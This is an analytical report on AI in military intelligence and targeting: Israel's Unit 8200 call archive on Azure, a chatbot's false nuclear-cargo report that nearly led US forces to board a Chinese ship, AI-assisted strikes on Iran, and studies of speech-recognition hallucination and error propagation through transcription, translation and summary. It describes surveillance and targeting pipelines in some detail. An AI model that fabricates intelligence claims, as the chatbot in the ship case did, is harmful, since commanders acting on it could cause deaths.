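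Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Other army units also buy storage from Microsoft, so the share that belonged to Unit 8200 is unknown. Three intelligence sources said that the unit's archive had helped the army plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza, but they did not say that the strikes depended on machine translations.

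The archive lets officers play back the calls, according to the Guardian's report as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is useful for checking translations, though the surveillance that makes it possible is the reason the archive caused a scandal. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* reported that the unit typically keeps the audio for about a month, and longer if intelligence officers need it. It isn't clear whether transcripts and translations are kept longer. If they are, an analyst who goes back to a two-month-old translation may find that the audio is gone, unless someone had decided to keep it.

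Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review in August, noting that its terms of service prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith said the reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's business records, not the ministry's files. They therefore couldn't confirm what was in the recordings or what anyone did with them.

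This probably did not end the archive. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

### Anonymous witnesses and official denials

The main investigations had different kinds of support, and the military answered each of them differently:

| Investigation | People interviewed | Other evidence | The military's answer |
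|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, February 2025 | Six current and former soldiers, 14 current and former technology company employees | Microsoft usage data, details of a contract | The tools produce targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy" |
| Washington Post, late 2024 | More than a dozen people familiar with the systems | Documents obtained by the Post | Claims that AI endangers lives are "off the mark" |
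| +972 Magazine, March 2025, on language models | Three security sources on the large model, and other intelligence sources | A public lecture by an officer | Professionals use the tools in "a rigorous process" |
| +972 Magazine, August 2025, on stored calls | 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources | Leaked Microsoft documents | Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on data storage or processing |

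Some of the witnesses have personal motives for talking. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI was an important reason the October 2023 Hamas attack surprised Israel, and an officer might well make that claim because he had lost an argument with Sariel. Different reporters may also have spoken to some of the same people without knowing it. Fortune (2024), which covered the Lavender report the day after it appeared, said it could not verify the unnamed sources.

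The military has at least as strong a reason to deny things. Its answers mostly describe procedures, and it declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about commercial AI. But its answer about Microsoft made a factual claim that an outsider could check. The army sent that answer after the article appeared, and within two months Microsoft had found evidence in its own records of the ministry's storage and AI use. The denial was at best misleading, even if one could argue over what "working with" means. This is a reason to give the army's other denials less weight when they come without evidence, though it doesn't make every accusation true.

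Israel almost certainly uses software to transcribe and translate Arabic calls. Officers have described it, Microsoft's data is consistent with it, and a rule about who must review translations would make little sense if there were no machine translations. Only one witness has described the payment error, but his account is specific, he doesn't claim that the error killed anyone, and his story fits the Post's account of tools that struggled with Arabic. The military's published answers don't address the error. It is reasonable to accept that it happened, but impossible to say how often it happens.

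The military's claim of greater accuracy has no more published support than the critics' fears. It told the Associated Press in a statement that the tools had many times helped to minimize civilian casualties. That may be right, because an analyst with access to more calls can also find the one in which a suspect says his children are in the house. The military has not released figures that would let anyone check.

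### Deaths in Lebanon, and the war with Iran

As far as is publicly known, nobody has traced a death to a mistranslated intercept. The Associated Press did closely examine a mistaken Israeli strike in Lebanon in November 2023, which hit a car carrying a woman, her mother and her three daughters. The strike killed the grandmother and the girls, who were 10, 12 and 14.

An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the past three years. He thought that in this case it had probably pinpointed a house, which the car then left. The error could have come from earlier faulty information about the house, or the attackers could have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed that the strike was a mistake but did not explain it. The military denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. Nobody in the article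 links the deaths to a translation. The agency's sources said that even people inside the system find it very hard to tell when AI has caused an error, because analysts combine it with so many other kinds of intelligence.

More recent reporting from Lebanon concerns systems that may not need to interpret what is said in a call. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* reconstructed the killing of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and residents of his village. His family said he was a former fighter who now did administrative work. Israel said he was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure.

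An AI specialist who used to work with defense firms told the newspaper that such systems combine phone locations, changes of SIM card, social media activity and sometimes banking or face recognition data. The Slovenian criminologist Vasji Badalic pointed out that relatives, or people who handle an armed group's money, can have communication patterns similar to a fighter's. A program that compares those patterns can mistake a bookkeeper for a fighter even if every translation is perfect. It is unclear what put Turmus on the list, or whether an officer listened to his calls. An officer who did might have learned more about his activities than the pattern of the calls could show.

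Unit 8200 also had a part in the operation that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, according to Sky TG24's *Unità 8200, chi c’è dietro le operazioni più sofisticate di Israele* (2026). Iranian officials mostly speak Persian, so the evidence about Arabic dialects would not apply directly. The Wall Street Journal's article on that war claims that AI can pick out and summarize relevant conversations. This is closer to a description of machine-written intercept summaries than any of the reporting on Gaza, but the article includes no example summary to compare with a call.

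## What has been reported about American and Ukrainian use

During the same war, a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo brought the American military close to boarding a Chinese vessel, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources. The incident is the closest public American case to a bad intercept summary reaching commanders, but it is only loosely similar. The chatbot worked from several kinds of intelligence, nobody has said that it misread a particular conversation, and the military was preparing to board the ship rather than strike it.

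### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The US government had promised not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, so commanders were probably quick to take the report seriously.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a detailed retelling of CNN's article, traces the events back to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had produced intelligence reporting on the manifest, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with the government's secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program.

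The analyst then used AI a second time to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian version of the story, says military officials trust this kind of report. All four of CNN's sources said the military began planning to intercept the ship. According to two sources cited in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

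Shortly before the operation, officials reviewed the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They therefore called off the boarding. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", so the difference may be small. If the chatbot searched secret holdings by itself, it must have had access to a classified network, so it probably wasn't an ordinary public website. The government could still have run a commercial model on its own computers.

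### Where the claim lost its source

The question was about intelligence reporting on the manifest, so the analyst was already one step removed from the manifest itself. But anyone with doubts at that point could still have asked Hawaii what the manifest listed.

The chatbot's answer was much harder to check because it was a conclusion drawn from several documents, and a reader needed to know which one supported the word "nuclear". Public accounts don't mention whether the answer included citations, which would have let the analyst open the original reports in a few minutes. Without them, the analyst would have had to redo by hand the search that the chatbot was meant to replace.

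Such an error could arise even if every source were accurate. Suppose the manifest lists frequency converters, which control the speed of factory motors. A public web page correctly explains that the same equipment can run the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and an intercepted message shows that the buyer once dealt with an Iranian company. A careful analyst would write that the cargo could have a nuclear use. If a chatbot left out "could", its claim would be unsupported. CNN was unable to determine what the ship was carrying, so nobody outside the government knows whether the real error was like this.

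The standard format then hid the problem from everybody else. According to The Maritime Executive, the report was formatted like any other, and officials only later worked out that AI had produced the contents. In the second use of AI, the software may have accurately rewritten the chatbot's false answer in the proper format. If so, comparing the finished report with the chatbot's answer would have revealed no discrepancy.

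Someone caught the error by reading closely, but it isn't clear why they did so. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no information on what checks the report had gone through before it reached the people preparing the operation. If a routine review before any boarding caught the error, the military can expect the same review to catch a similar mistake next time. If one officer happened to have doubts, the military was lucky, as the Israeli army was with its payment error.

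The stakes may also have helped. Boarding a Chinese ship could start a confrontation with a nuclear power, so senior people had good reason to ask how reliable the intelligence was. They have less reason to ask about one building on a list of several hundred. Even if nobody had asked, the boarding party would have seen what was in the containers, though perhaps during a crisis with Beijing, whereas an air strike may leave nothing to inspect.

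### How much four unnamed sources can establish

Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a later request for comment. There is therefore no official confirmation or denial. Because four sources agree on the outline, something close to this probably happened. The claims that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" are much less well supported, since they rest on the judgment of one or two people and the cargo remains unknown.

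Most people learned of the case from other outlets, some of which changed details when condensing CNN's article. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* differs from CNN's article on who combined the intelligence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the details of the boarding party to all four sources, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes them to two.

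| Detail | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| The supposed cargo | "components of a nuclear weapons program" (Lillis and Cohen) | "nuclear arms on board" (TechRadar, in a headline) |
| Who combined the secret and public material | The chatbot (Hindustan Times) | The analyst, who fed the mix to the chatbot (The Indian Express) |
| Sources for the boarding preparations | Two (Outlook India) | Four (Ynet) |
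| The government's own AI tools | Copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick" (Hindustan Times) | "Not necessarily fundamentally different" from commercial ones (Ynet) |

The most dramatic change is from components to finished weapons, but the disagreement over who combined the material matters more for understanding the error. An analyst who chose the documents had presumably seen them and could have noticed that they didn't support the answer. If the chatbot chose them, the analyst may never have seen the signals intelligence. In most of the accounts, the chatbot did the combining, so that version is more likely to be right. Readers of these articles can check CNN's text, but the commanders who received the analyst's report apparently had no easy way to see the material it was based on.

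### Whether it was a single accident

One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common. Some officials, including some who broadly support military use of AI, blamed pressure to produce intelligence faster. Several sources thought that younger analysts trusted the tools too readily because they were used to chatbots. That may be true, but older colleagues tend to say this about new tools, and CNN's sources did not compare how often younger and older analysts make such mistakes.

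The number of users is better documented. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the Defense Department used GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the platform as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyze images. Researching and formatting documents is roughly what the analyst did, though nobody has established that the analyst used GenAI.mil.

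At that volume, one serious error in every million prompts would still mean ten or more in five months. Most prompts surely concern routine office work and could never lead to a boarding. The public knows of only one near miss in detail, and can't tell from that one case whether such errors are rare or people seldom discover and report them.

Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools with different safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level. Supporters of the strategy argue that the United States must not fall behind China in adopting the technology. One source familiar with current policy said the use of AI in targeting was growing, with "no real guidance" on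 how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the relevant inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wrote that professional standards should ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No human analyst has ever met that standard for ordinary errors, so the standard is more useful as a demand for checking than as a test for tools to pass. The senators relied on press reports, so their letter doesn't confirm CNN's story. An inspector general with full access could confirm it, because the chatbot may have logged the analyst's question and its answer.

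### Language models in the war with Iran

Other reporting on the war concerns software that helped choose what to bomb. Much of it involves Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), President Donald Trump launched the air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, within hours of declaring that the government would stop using them. Anthropic had refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Desmarais, *AI on the battlefield*, 2026), and the Pentagon canceled its contract and turned to OpenAI.

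Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign and enabled American forces to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate gives an idea of how many target folders reviewers may have had to handle. It doesn't show how long they spent on each one, because many people can work at once and a military may prepare targets years before a war.

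A report that the military "used Claude" for targeting doesn't reveal whether the model summarized calls, searched databases or ranked possible targets. No public report has traced an American strike in Iran to a particular machine-generated summary of a call.

The deadliest known mistake of the campaign seems to have had a different cause. In late February an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the total death toll at more than 150. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information that didn't show the school.

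The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: people missed a note from an intelligence analyst who had noticed the school, and systems didn't communicate with each other. The note was in a tool with no link to the target database, so people who looked up the building in the database didn't see the correction.

The senators' letter refers to an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data, while Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. Both can be right, because people are responsible for updating a database, and if they don't, software can pass on the old entry faster than anyone checks it. No mistranslated or badly summarized call was involved, but intercept summaries can have the same problem. If a linguist corrects a summary only in the translation tool and the target folder already contains the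 old sentence, the nominating analyst will go on reading the old version.

### The CIA's first machine-written report

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in 2026 that the agency had produced its first intelligence report generated entirely by AI, according to *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, an article in the intelligence newsletter Ujasusi. Two years earlier, the agency was already using software to translate foreign material and alert analysts to possible developments, Fortune (2024) reported.

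The announcement doesn't show how good the report was. "Fully AI-generated" means only that a machine wrote it. Such a report could still be safer than the one about the ship if its readers know how it was made and can open the sources. The CIA can at least label it as AI-generated, which the analyst in the ship case apparently didn't do.

Ellis also said that the CIA can't allow a single company to constrain its capabilities, and the newsletter describes a strategy of using several suppliers. This protects the agency from a dispute like the one with Anthropic. It also requires more testing, because a new model may make different errors from the model it replaces, such as dropping a "maybe" that the old model kept.

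### Russian radio in Ukraine

Outside Israel, the clearest public example of software processing intercepted speech comes from the war in Ukraine. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, many Russian soldiers talked over unencrypted radios, and amateurs as well as armies could record them. In April 2022, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that Primer, an American company that sells AI tools to intelligence analysts, had adapted its software to this traffic. The software reduced the noise, transcribed the Russian, translated it into English and highlighted statements that might matter on the battlefield. Primer said it had retrained its models to recognize soldiers' informal names for weapons and vehicles.

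This closely resembles the cascade in the invented phone call, with highlighting in place of the final summary. The account is a vendor's description of its own product. It shows that the company could build such a system, but not how often the system was right or whether Ukrainian commanders chose targets from its output.

Vendors' claims about the same war can be hard to assess even when they include a number. Fortune reports that another contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict the full-scale invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty. One correct forecast can't show whether 80% was the right figure. Readers would also need to see the company's other forecasts, including any that failed. Predicting an invasion from many sources is also a different task from correctly reporting what one soldier told another.

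Radio traffic is in some ways harder to interpret than a phone call, because the speakers use call signs instead of names, talk in short bursts over engine noise, and use a lot of slang. Russian soldiers call a dead man a "two-hundred" and a wounded man a "three-hundred", so "two three-hundreds" means two wounded men. A program that translates the numbers literally produces nonsense, and a program that then tries to interpret that translation could report a count of 600.

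Most Ukrainians understand Russian, so a Ukrainian analyst who finds a strange number in a transcript can play the few seconds of audio and hear what the soldier said. An Israeli commander reading Hebrew translations or an American reading Primer's English may not be able to do the same. For Ukrainian analysts, the software mainly saves time in finding the right part of the recording, and its translation into English is of little use.

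## How errors pass from speech recognition to translation to summary

When the speech recognizer in a cascade gets a word wrong, the translation program and the summarizer have to work with the wrong word. Unlike a Ukrainian analyst, they can't replay the recording.

### Counting wrong words

Engineers usually grade a recognizer by its word error rate (WER). They line up its transcript with one that a careful person made from the same recording, and count the words that the recognizer replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). Then they divide by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

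WER = (S + D + I) / N

The result can exceed 100% because a recognizer can add any number of words. The formula's main weakness is that it gives every word the same weight.

Suppose the brother in the invented call had padded his fifteen words of Spanish with ten fillers, such as *eh* and *pues* ("well"). A recognizer that dropped all ten would have a word error rate of 10/25, or 40%, but an analyst would lose very little. Another recognizer might make only one error, writing *jefe* instead of *jueves*, the word that the linguist had marked as less than certain. Its error rate would be 1/25, or 4%, but *viene el jefe con la bomba* means "the boss is coming with the pump", or "with the bomb". This loses the day and makes the visitor, who had no name or title in the original, seem important.

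Harmless recognition errors are common. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026), OpenAI's recognizer Whisper transcribed meetings in which each participant wore a headset microphone. Its word error rate was about 24%, but language models using its transcripts did nearly as well as before at predicting whom a speaker was addressing and who would talk next. Many of the errors were missing filler words, but a recognizer that got a quarter of the names wrong could have the same error rate.

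### What a later program cannot get back

Information theory has a result about chains like this one. The mutual information between two things, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality applies when something makes Z from Y alone, without another look at X:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, processing Y cannot yield more information about X than Y already contained. For a cascade, let M be what the caller meant, A the audio, T the transcript, E the English translation and S the summary. Then

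I(M; S) ≤ I(M; E) ≤ I(M; T) ≤ I(M; A)

The Spanish phrase *viene el jueves* means "he's coming on Thursday" when spoken with falling intonation and "is he coming on Thursday?" when spoken with rising intonation. The difference is audible in a clear recording but lost in a transcript without punctuation. Because English uses a different word order for the question, the translation program has to choose between the statement and the question.

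Suppose nine in ten such sentences are statements. A program that always writes a statement will be right 90% of the time, but its output contains no information about this particular caller, because it would have written the same thing either way. The guess is based on how people generally talk, and the one wrong sentence in ten is as fluent as the other nine.

Such guesses work best on routine calls, but intelligence services are mostly looking for unusual ones. The guesses also depend on the model's training. A model trained on family conversations may favour "pump", while one trained on intelligence reports may favour "bomb".

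Designers can get around the inequality by giving a later program something besides the previous program's output. If the translator also receives yesterday's call, in which the brother ordered a pump, it can resolve the ambiguity. A link back to the audio can help in the same way. Damage to a word also doesn't always lose information. If the brother later adds that Thursday suits him, the day is still in the transcript, and a good summarizer may find it.

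### Multiplying small errors

Suppose a claim comes through recognition intact with probability 0.90, through translation with probability 0.95 and through summarization with probability 0.97. These numbers are invented, but each would look respectable in a test of one program. If the errors are independent, the claim survives all three stages with probability

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.83

and a summary with five claims is wholly right with probability 0.83⁵, or about 39%.

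Treating errors as independent is a poor assumption, though. A bad line damages many words in the same call, so wrong claims cluster. The next table keeps the average survival rate of claims at 83% and changes only how the errors are distributed.

| Where the errors fall | Five-claim summaries that are wholly right |
|---|---|
| Independently, everywhere | 39% |
| Half the calls are clear (97% of claims survive) and half are bad (69%) | 51% |
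| All in the worst 17% of calls, where no claim survives | 83% |

When errors cluster, more summaries are error-free, but the bad summaries are worse. Clustering helps an analyst who knows which calls were bad, but misleads one who has checked a few clear calls and concluded that the system is reliable.

Other effects change the average itself. Translation programs do worse on garbled input, so a figure of 0.95 from clean text is too high for calls that the recognizer has already damaged. But translation can also repair errors. If the translator uses the surrounding sentences to correct three in ten of the recognizer's damaged claims, the first probability in effect rises from 0.90 to 0.93, and the share of wholly correct summaries rises from 39% to about 46%. The multiplication illustrates how much these errors can matter, but only measurements can show how accurate a real system is.

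### Speech that nobody uttered

Speech recognizers sometimes produce whole sentences that are not in the recording. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper for this in April and May 2023, so their figures are dated. They used nearly 40 hours of English interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group who did not, cut into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

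Whisper tended to invent something different each time it transcribed the same audio. The team therefore looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the human transcript, and checked them by hand. They found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something harmful, such as describing violence, making up names and relatives, or thanking viewers of a nonexistent video.

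One speaker mentioned "three guys who take care of me", but Whisper's transcript added names, made an uncle the leader of some "related units", and ended with "So I was able to command the inmates." An analyst looking for a chain of command would have found false evidence of one. Koenecke and colleagues point out that readers can work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". An invented sentence contains no such clue, although the two kinds of error can have a similar effect on the word error rate.

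Pauses seem to be part of the reason Whisper invents text. Speakers with aphasia were silent or barely audible for 41% of the recording time, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their segments, compared with 1.2%. It was also more likely to invent text in segments with a larger share of silence, even after the team accounted for aphasia and word count.

The method misses any invention that Whisper repeated identically, so 1.4% is probably too low for these recordings. By December 2023 Whisper had improved, and only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions. The team found none when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favors the competitors, because the team had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, and another recognizer may fail on different ones. The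 Microsoft result is mildly reassuring about the Israeli army's use of Azure for transcription, though a phone call in Gaza is much harder to transcribe than an interview.

### Newer recognizers

Speech recognition still handles sound without speech poorly. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Whisper noises and natural sounds. Whisper large-v3, a later version of the program, wrote text for 40.3% of these sounds, often fillers or phrases from subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same version on their own collection of sounds. They cut this to 27.3% by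 adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The two collections presumably contain different sounds, so neither percentage would apply to a collection of intercepts.

Other companies' recognizers also produce text from recordings with no intelligible speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files containing only noise. Qwen3-ASR, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote text for 25.2% of the files, while the researchers' own system, designed to recognize when a signal is uncertain, did so for 4.5%. In one example, *HalluAudio* (2026) asked models what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." One small model correctly answered that there was white noise.

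The same recognizers seem to invent very little when they transcribe ordinary speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), from the developers of a competing program, reports an invention rate below 0.4% for a version of Qwen3-ASR in each of five kinds of benchmark recording. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure to a military customer even if the customer's recordings are full of ringing, wind and people walking away from the phone. Engineers can use software to remove stretches without speech before recognition, but on a bad line that software may have trouble telling a faint voice from noise.

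Phone calls fall between these extremes. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) tested two language models that accept speech, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, on European Parliament recordings and on CALLHOME, a collection of English phone conversations.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Utterances labeled as containing invented text |
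|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, English | 7.0% and 7.2% | 1.1% for both models |
| Phone calls, English | 20.9% and 18.7% | 20.6% and 15.8% |

The researchers labeled inventions with a formula that adds the word error rate to a measure of how far the meaning had drifted. They set its threshold on parliamentary speech, where the formula missed more than half of the inventions, but almost everything it labeled an invention was one. It may behave differently on phone speech, where one mistake in a two-word utterance gives a word error rate of 50%, so some of the phone utterances labeled as inventions may be ordinary mishearings. The rise from parliamentary to phone speech is large enough that it would remain even if many utterances were mislabeled, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

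These rates are for English, the language with the most training material. Palestinian Arabic is probably harder to recognize, so 20% is probably an optimistic figure for those calls. In the invented example, if a claim depends on three words (who, what and when) and each is recognized correctly with probability 0.80, the claim survives recognition about half the time instead of 90%, and only about 2% of five-claim summaries would be entirely correct. This calculation overstates the damage, since many errors affect filler words and speakers repeat themselves. But it shows how little good translation and summarization can help after poor speech recognition.

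Speech recognizers are generally more likely to invent text when recordings are unfamiliar. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 recognizers on speech from courtrooms, medical consultations, air traffic control and other settings. Sets of recordings that differed more from clean audiobook readings had higher rates of invention, with a correlation of 0.91. In one medical recording, "probably I, I had asthma" became "What about Erasmus?" The study also found that a recognizer with a low word error rate can still produce dangerous inventions.

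A second language model is of limited help in spotting the inventions. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), language models that could compare Whisper's transcript with a correct one reached an F1 score of at most 58.7%. (F1 combines the share of inventions caught with the share of alarms that were right.) Without the correct transcript, which an army relying on speech recognition wouldn't have, the score fell to 32.8%.

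### Summaries made from bad transcripts

A transcript can contain many errors without much harm to its summary, provided that the source is long. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, started with accurate transcripts of 35 product, research and parliamentary meetings. They converted the transcripts to synthetic speech, added echo and increasing amounts of office noise, and transcribed the audio with Whisper. Four language models then summarized every version, and GPT-4o mini compared the summaries in pairs.

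Quality did not drop by a statistically significant amount until the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold varied from 7% to 30% depending on the model. The two models that Waldendorf and colleagues tested on phone calls have word error rates about at this threshold.

The comparison understates how much transcription errors would harm a summary of an intercept. The meetings averaged 592 utterances, so a fact that Whisper garbled once had a good chance of coming up again, while the brother mentions Thursday only once. The judge also compared overall quality, and a summary with one false name may still read better than its rival. Faithfulness tests check statements one by one for this reason.

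Shapira and colleagues then corrected one kind of word at a time to see which errors most harmed the summaries. For GPT-4o mini, correcting names gave the most improvement for the work involved, followed closely by correcting all content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Correcting only the verbs or only the adverbs helped very little. In the worst transcripts, correcting the content words reduced the share of wrong words from about 90% to about 40%, and the resulting summaries were much better than those from uncorrected transcripts with the same error rate. A linguist with only ten minutes for a transcript should probably check the names first. However, verbs may matter more in intercepts than in meetings, because "he'll bring it" and "he'll fix it" could lead to different target folders.

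A transcript can also have every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) argues that routine office meetings may not need a perfect verbatim transcript as long as the summary is accurate, and outlines a test of how much accuracy depends on both the words and the speaker labels. The word error rate of a single utterance doesn't reflect a swapped label. In an intercepted conversation, a swap could misidentify the recipient of an order as the person who gave it.

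### Cascades and direct models

A direct model receives the audio, so in theory it can use everything a transcript leaves out. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether such models do so. It compared each of three speech models with a cascade that paired Whisper with the same language model used inside that speech model, so any difference would come from how the two systems handled the audio and not from one having a better language model.

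One of the direct models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong category 96% of the time. In most of those cases the transcript was correct and the language model they share had misclassified the story. In another test, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue that the question was about Canada, and both answered New York instead of Toronto.

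Billa then examined the internal activity of Ultravox and another model, Qwen2-Audio. When he erased the parts that carried text, accuracy fell to almost nothing on every task. Pitch and loudness were still present inside the models, but Ultravox hardly used them on natural speech. So the data-processing inequality no longer limits such a model, but the model in effect makes a transcript anyway. Billa attributes this to training that doesn't reward a model for using tone, and thinks better training could fix it.

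When other voices babbled as loudly as the speaker, the stronger of Billa's Whisper cascades lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks. At judging whether a spoken review was positive, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points more accurate than that cascade on clear speech but 5.6 points less accurate in loud babble. A buyer who had tested the two only on clear recordings would have picked the wrong one for noisy calls.

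The direct approach did better on sarcasm. Gemini classified about 68% of television clips correctly, and the cascade about 60%. That difference could matter when a caller jokes about blowing something up. Billa's results come from English, mostly from synthetic voices, and from models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence about why direct models fall short of expectations than about which system to buy now.

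*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 speech translation systems on 13 language pairs, none involving Arabic, and in conditions that included noise, accents and hesitant speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but their lead was shrinking. Two speech-capable language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched the best cascades on standard recordings and sometimes beat them.

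The direct models did clearly better on one measure, the drop in translation quality from standard Mandarin to regional dialects. The drop was 32 to 49% for cascades, about 18% for Voxtral and about 20% for Qwen3-Omni. This may be because a recognizer that forces dialect into standard words discards sounds that a direct model can still use. Whether the same holds for Arabic is an important open question for Unit 8200.

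A single speech model can also either translate directly or write a transcript first and then translate it. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) compared the two methods. Transcribing first scored about 5 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Direct translation improved with more training examples, and in Catalan it nearly caught up. Militaries have few human translations of intercepted calls in rare dialects, so transcribing first may remain the better method for them for some time.

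A cascade leaves a transcript to check and lets engineers replace a weak part. Papi and colleagues found, for example, that errors about the gender of people in a sentence depended mostly on which language model followed the recognizer.

### Passing the doubt along

A recognizer usually scores several candidates before it outputs a word. In the invented call it might have given *jueves* a probability of 0.55 and *jefe* 0.40. Most of the damage from a wrong choice occurs because the translator never receives the second candidate. Designers can pass on a short list of alternative transcripts, or attach a confidence score to each word, as NSA linguists did with their A%, B% and C%. By the data-processing inequality, the whole list contains at least as much information about the call as its first entry, but a translation program trained mostly on clean text may not make good use of it.

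Waldendorf and colleagues used a measure of model confidence to flag suspicious utterances in Qwen-2-Audio's output on the phone calls. The measure, perplexity, is high when a model gave low probability to the words it wrote. Among 1,000 utterances, about 206 contained inventions by their automatic labels. The method flagged 379, about 171 of them correctly. A linguist who listened only to the flagged 38% would therefore find most of the inventions but miss about 35. A similar measure found only 55% of the inventions in Voxtral's output.

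The researchers also trained detectors on patterns inside the models, and these worked better than the simple scores on parliamentary speech. On the phone calls, one detector caught 96% of Qwen-2-Audio's inventions but flagged 76% of all utterances, so it would save a linguist very little time.

The recognizer's confidence score also applies only to the word, not its meaning. If the brother says *bomba* clearly, the score can be high even when the translation program wrongly outputs "bomb". Each program would have to output a measure of its own uncertainty, and the summarizer would have to include that uncertainty in the summary.

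### MATERIAL

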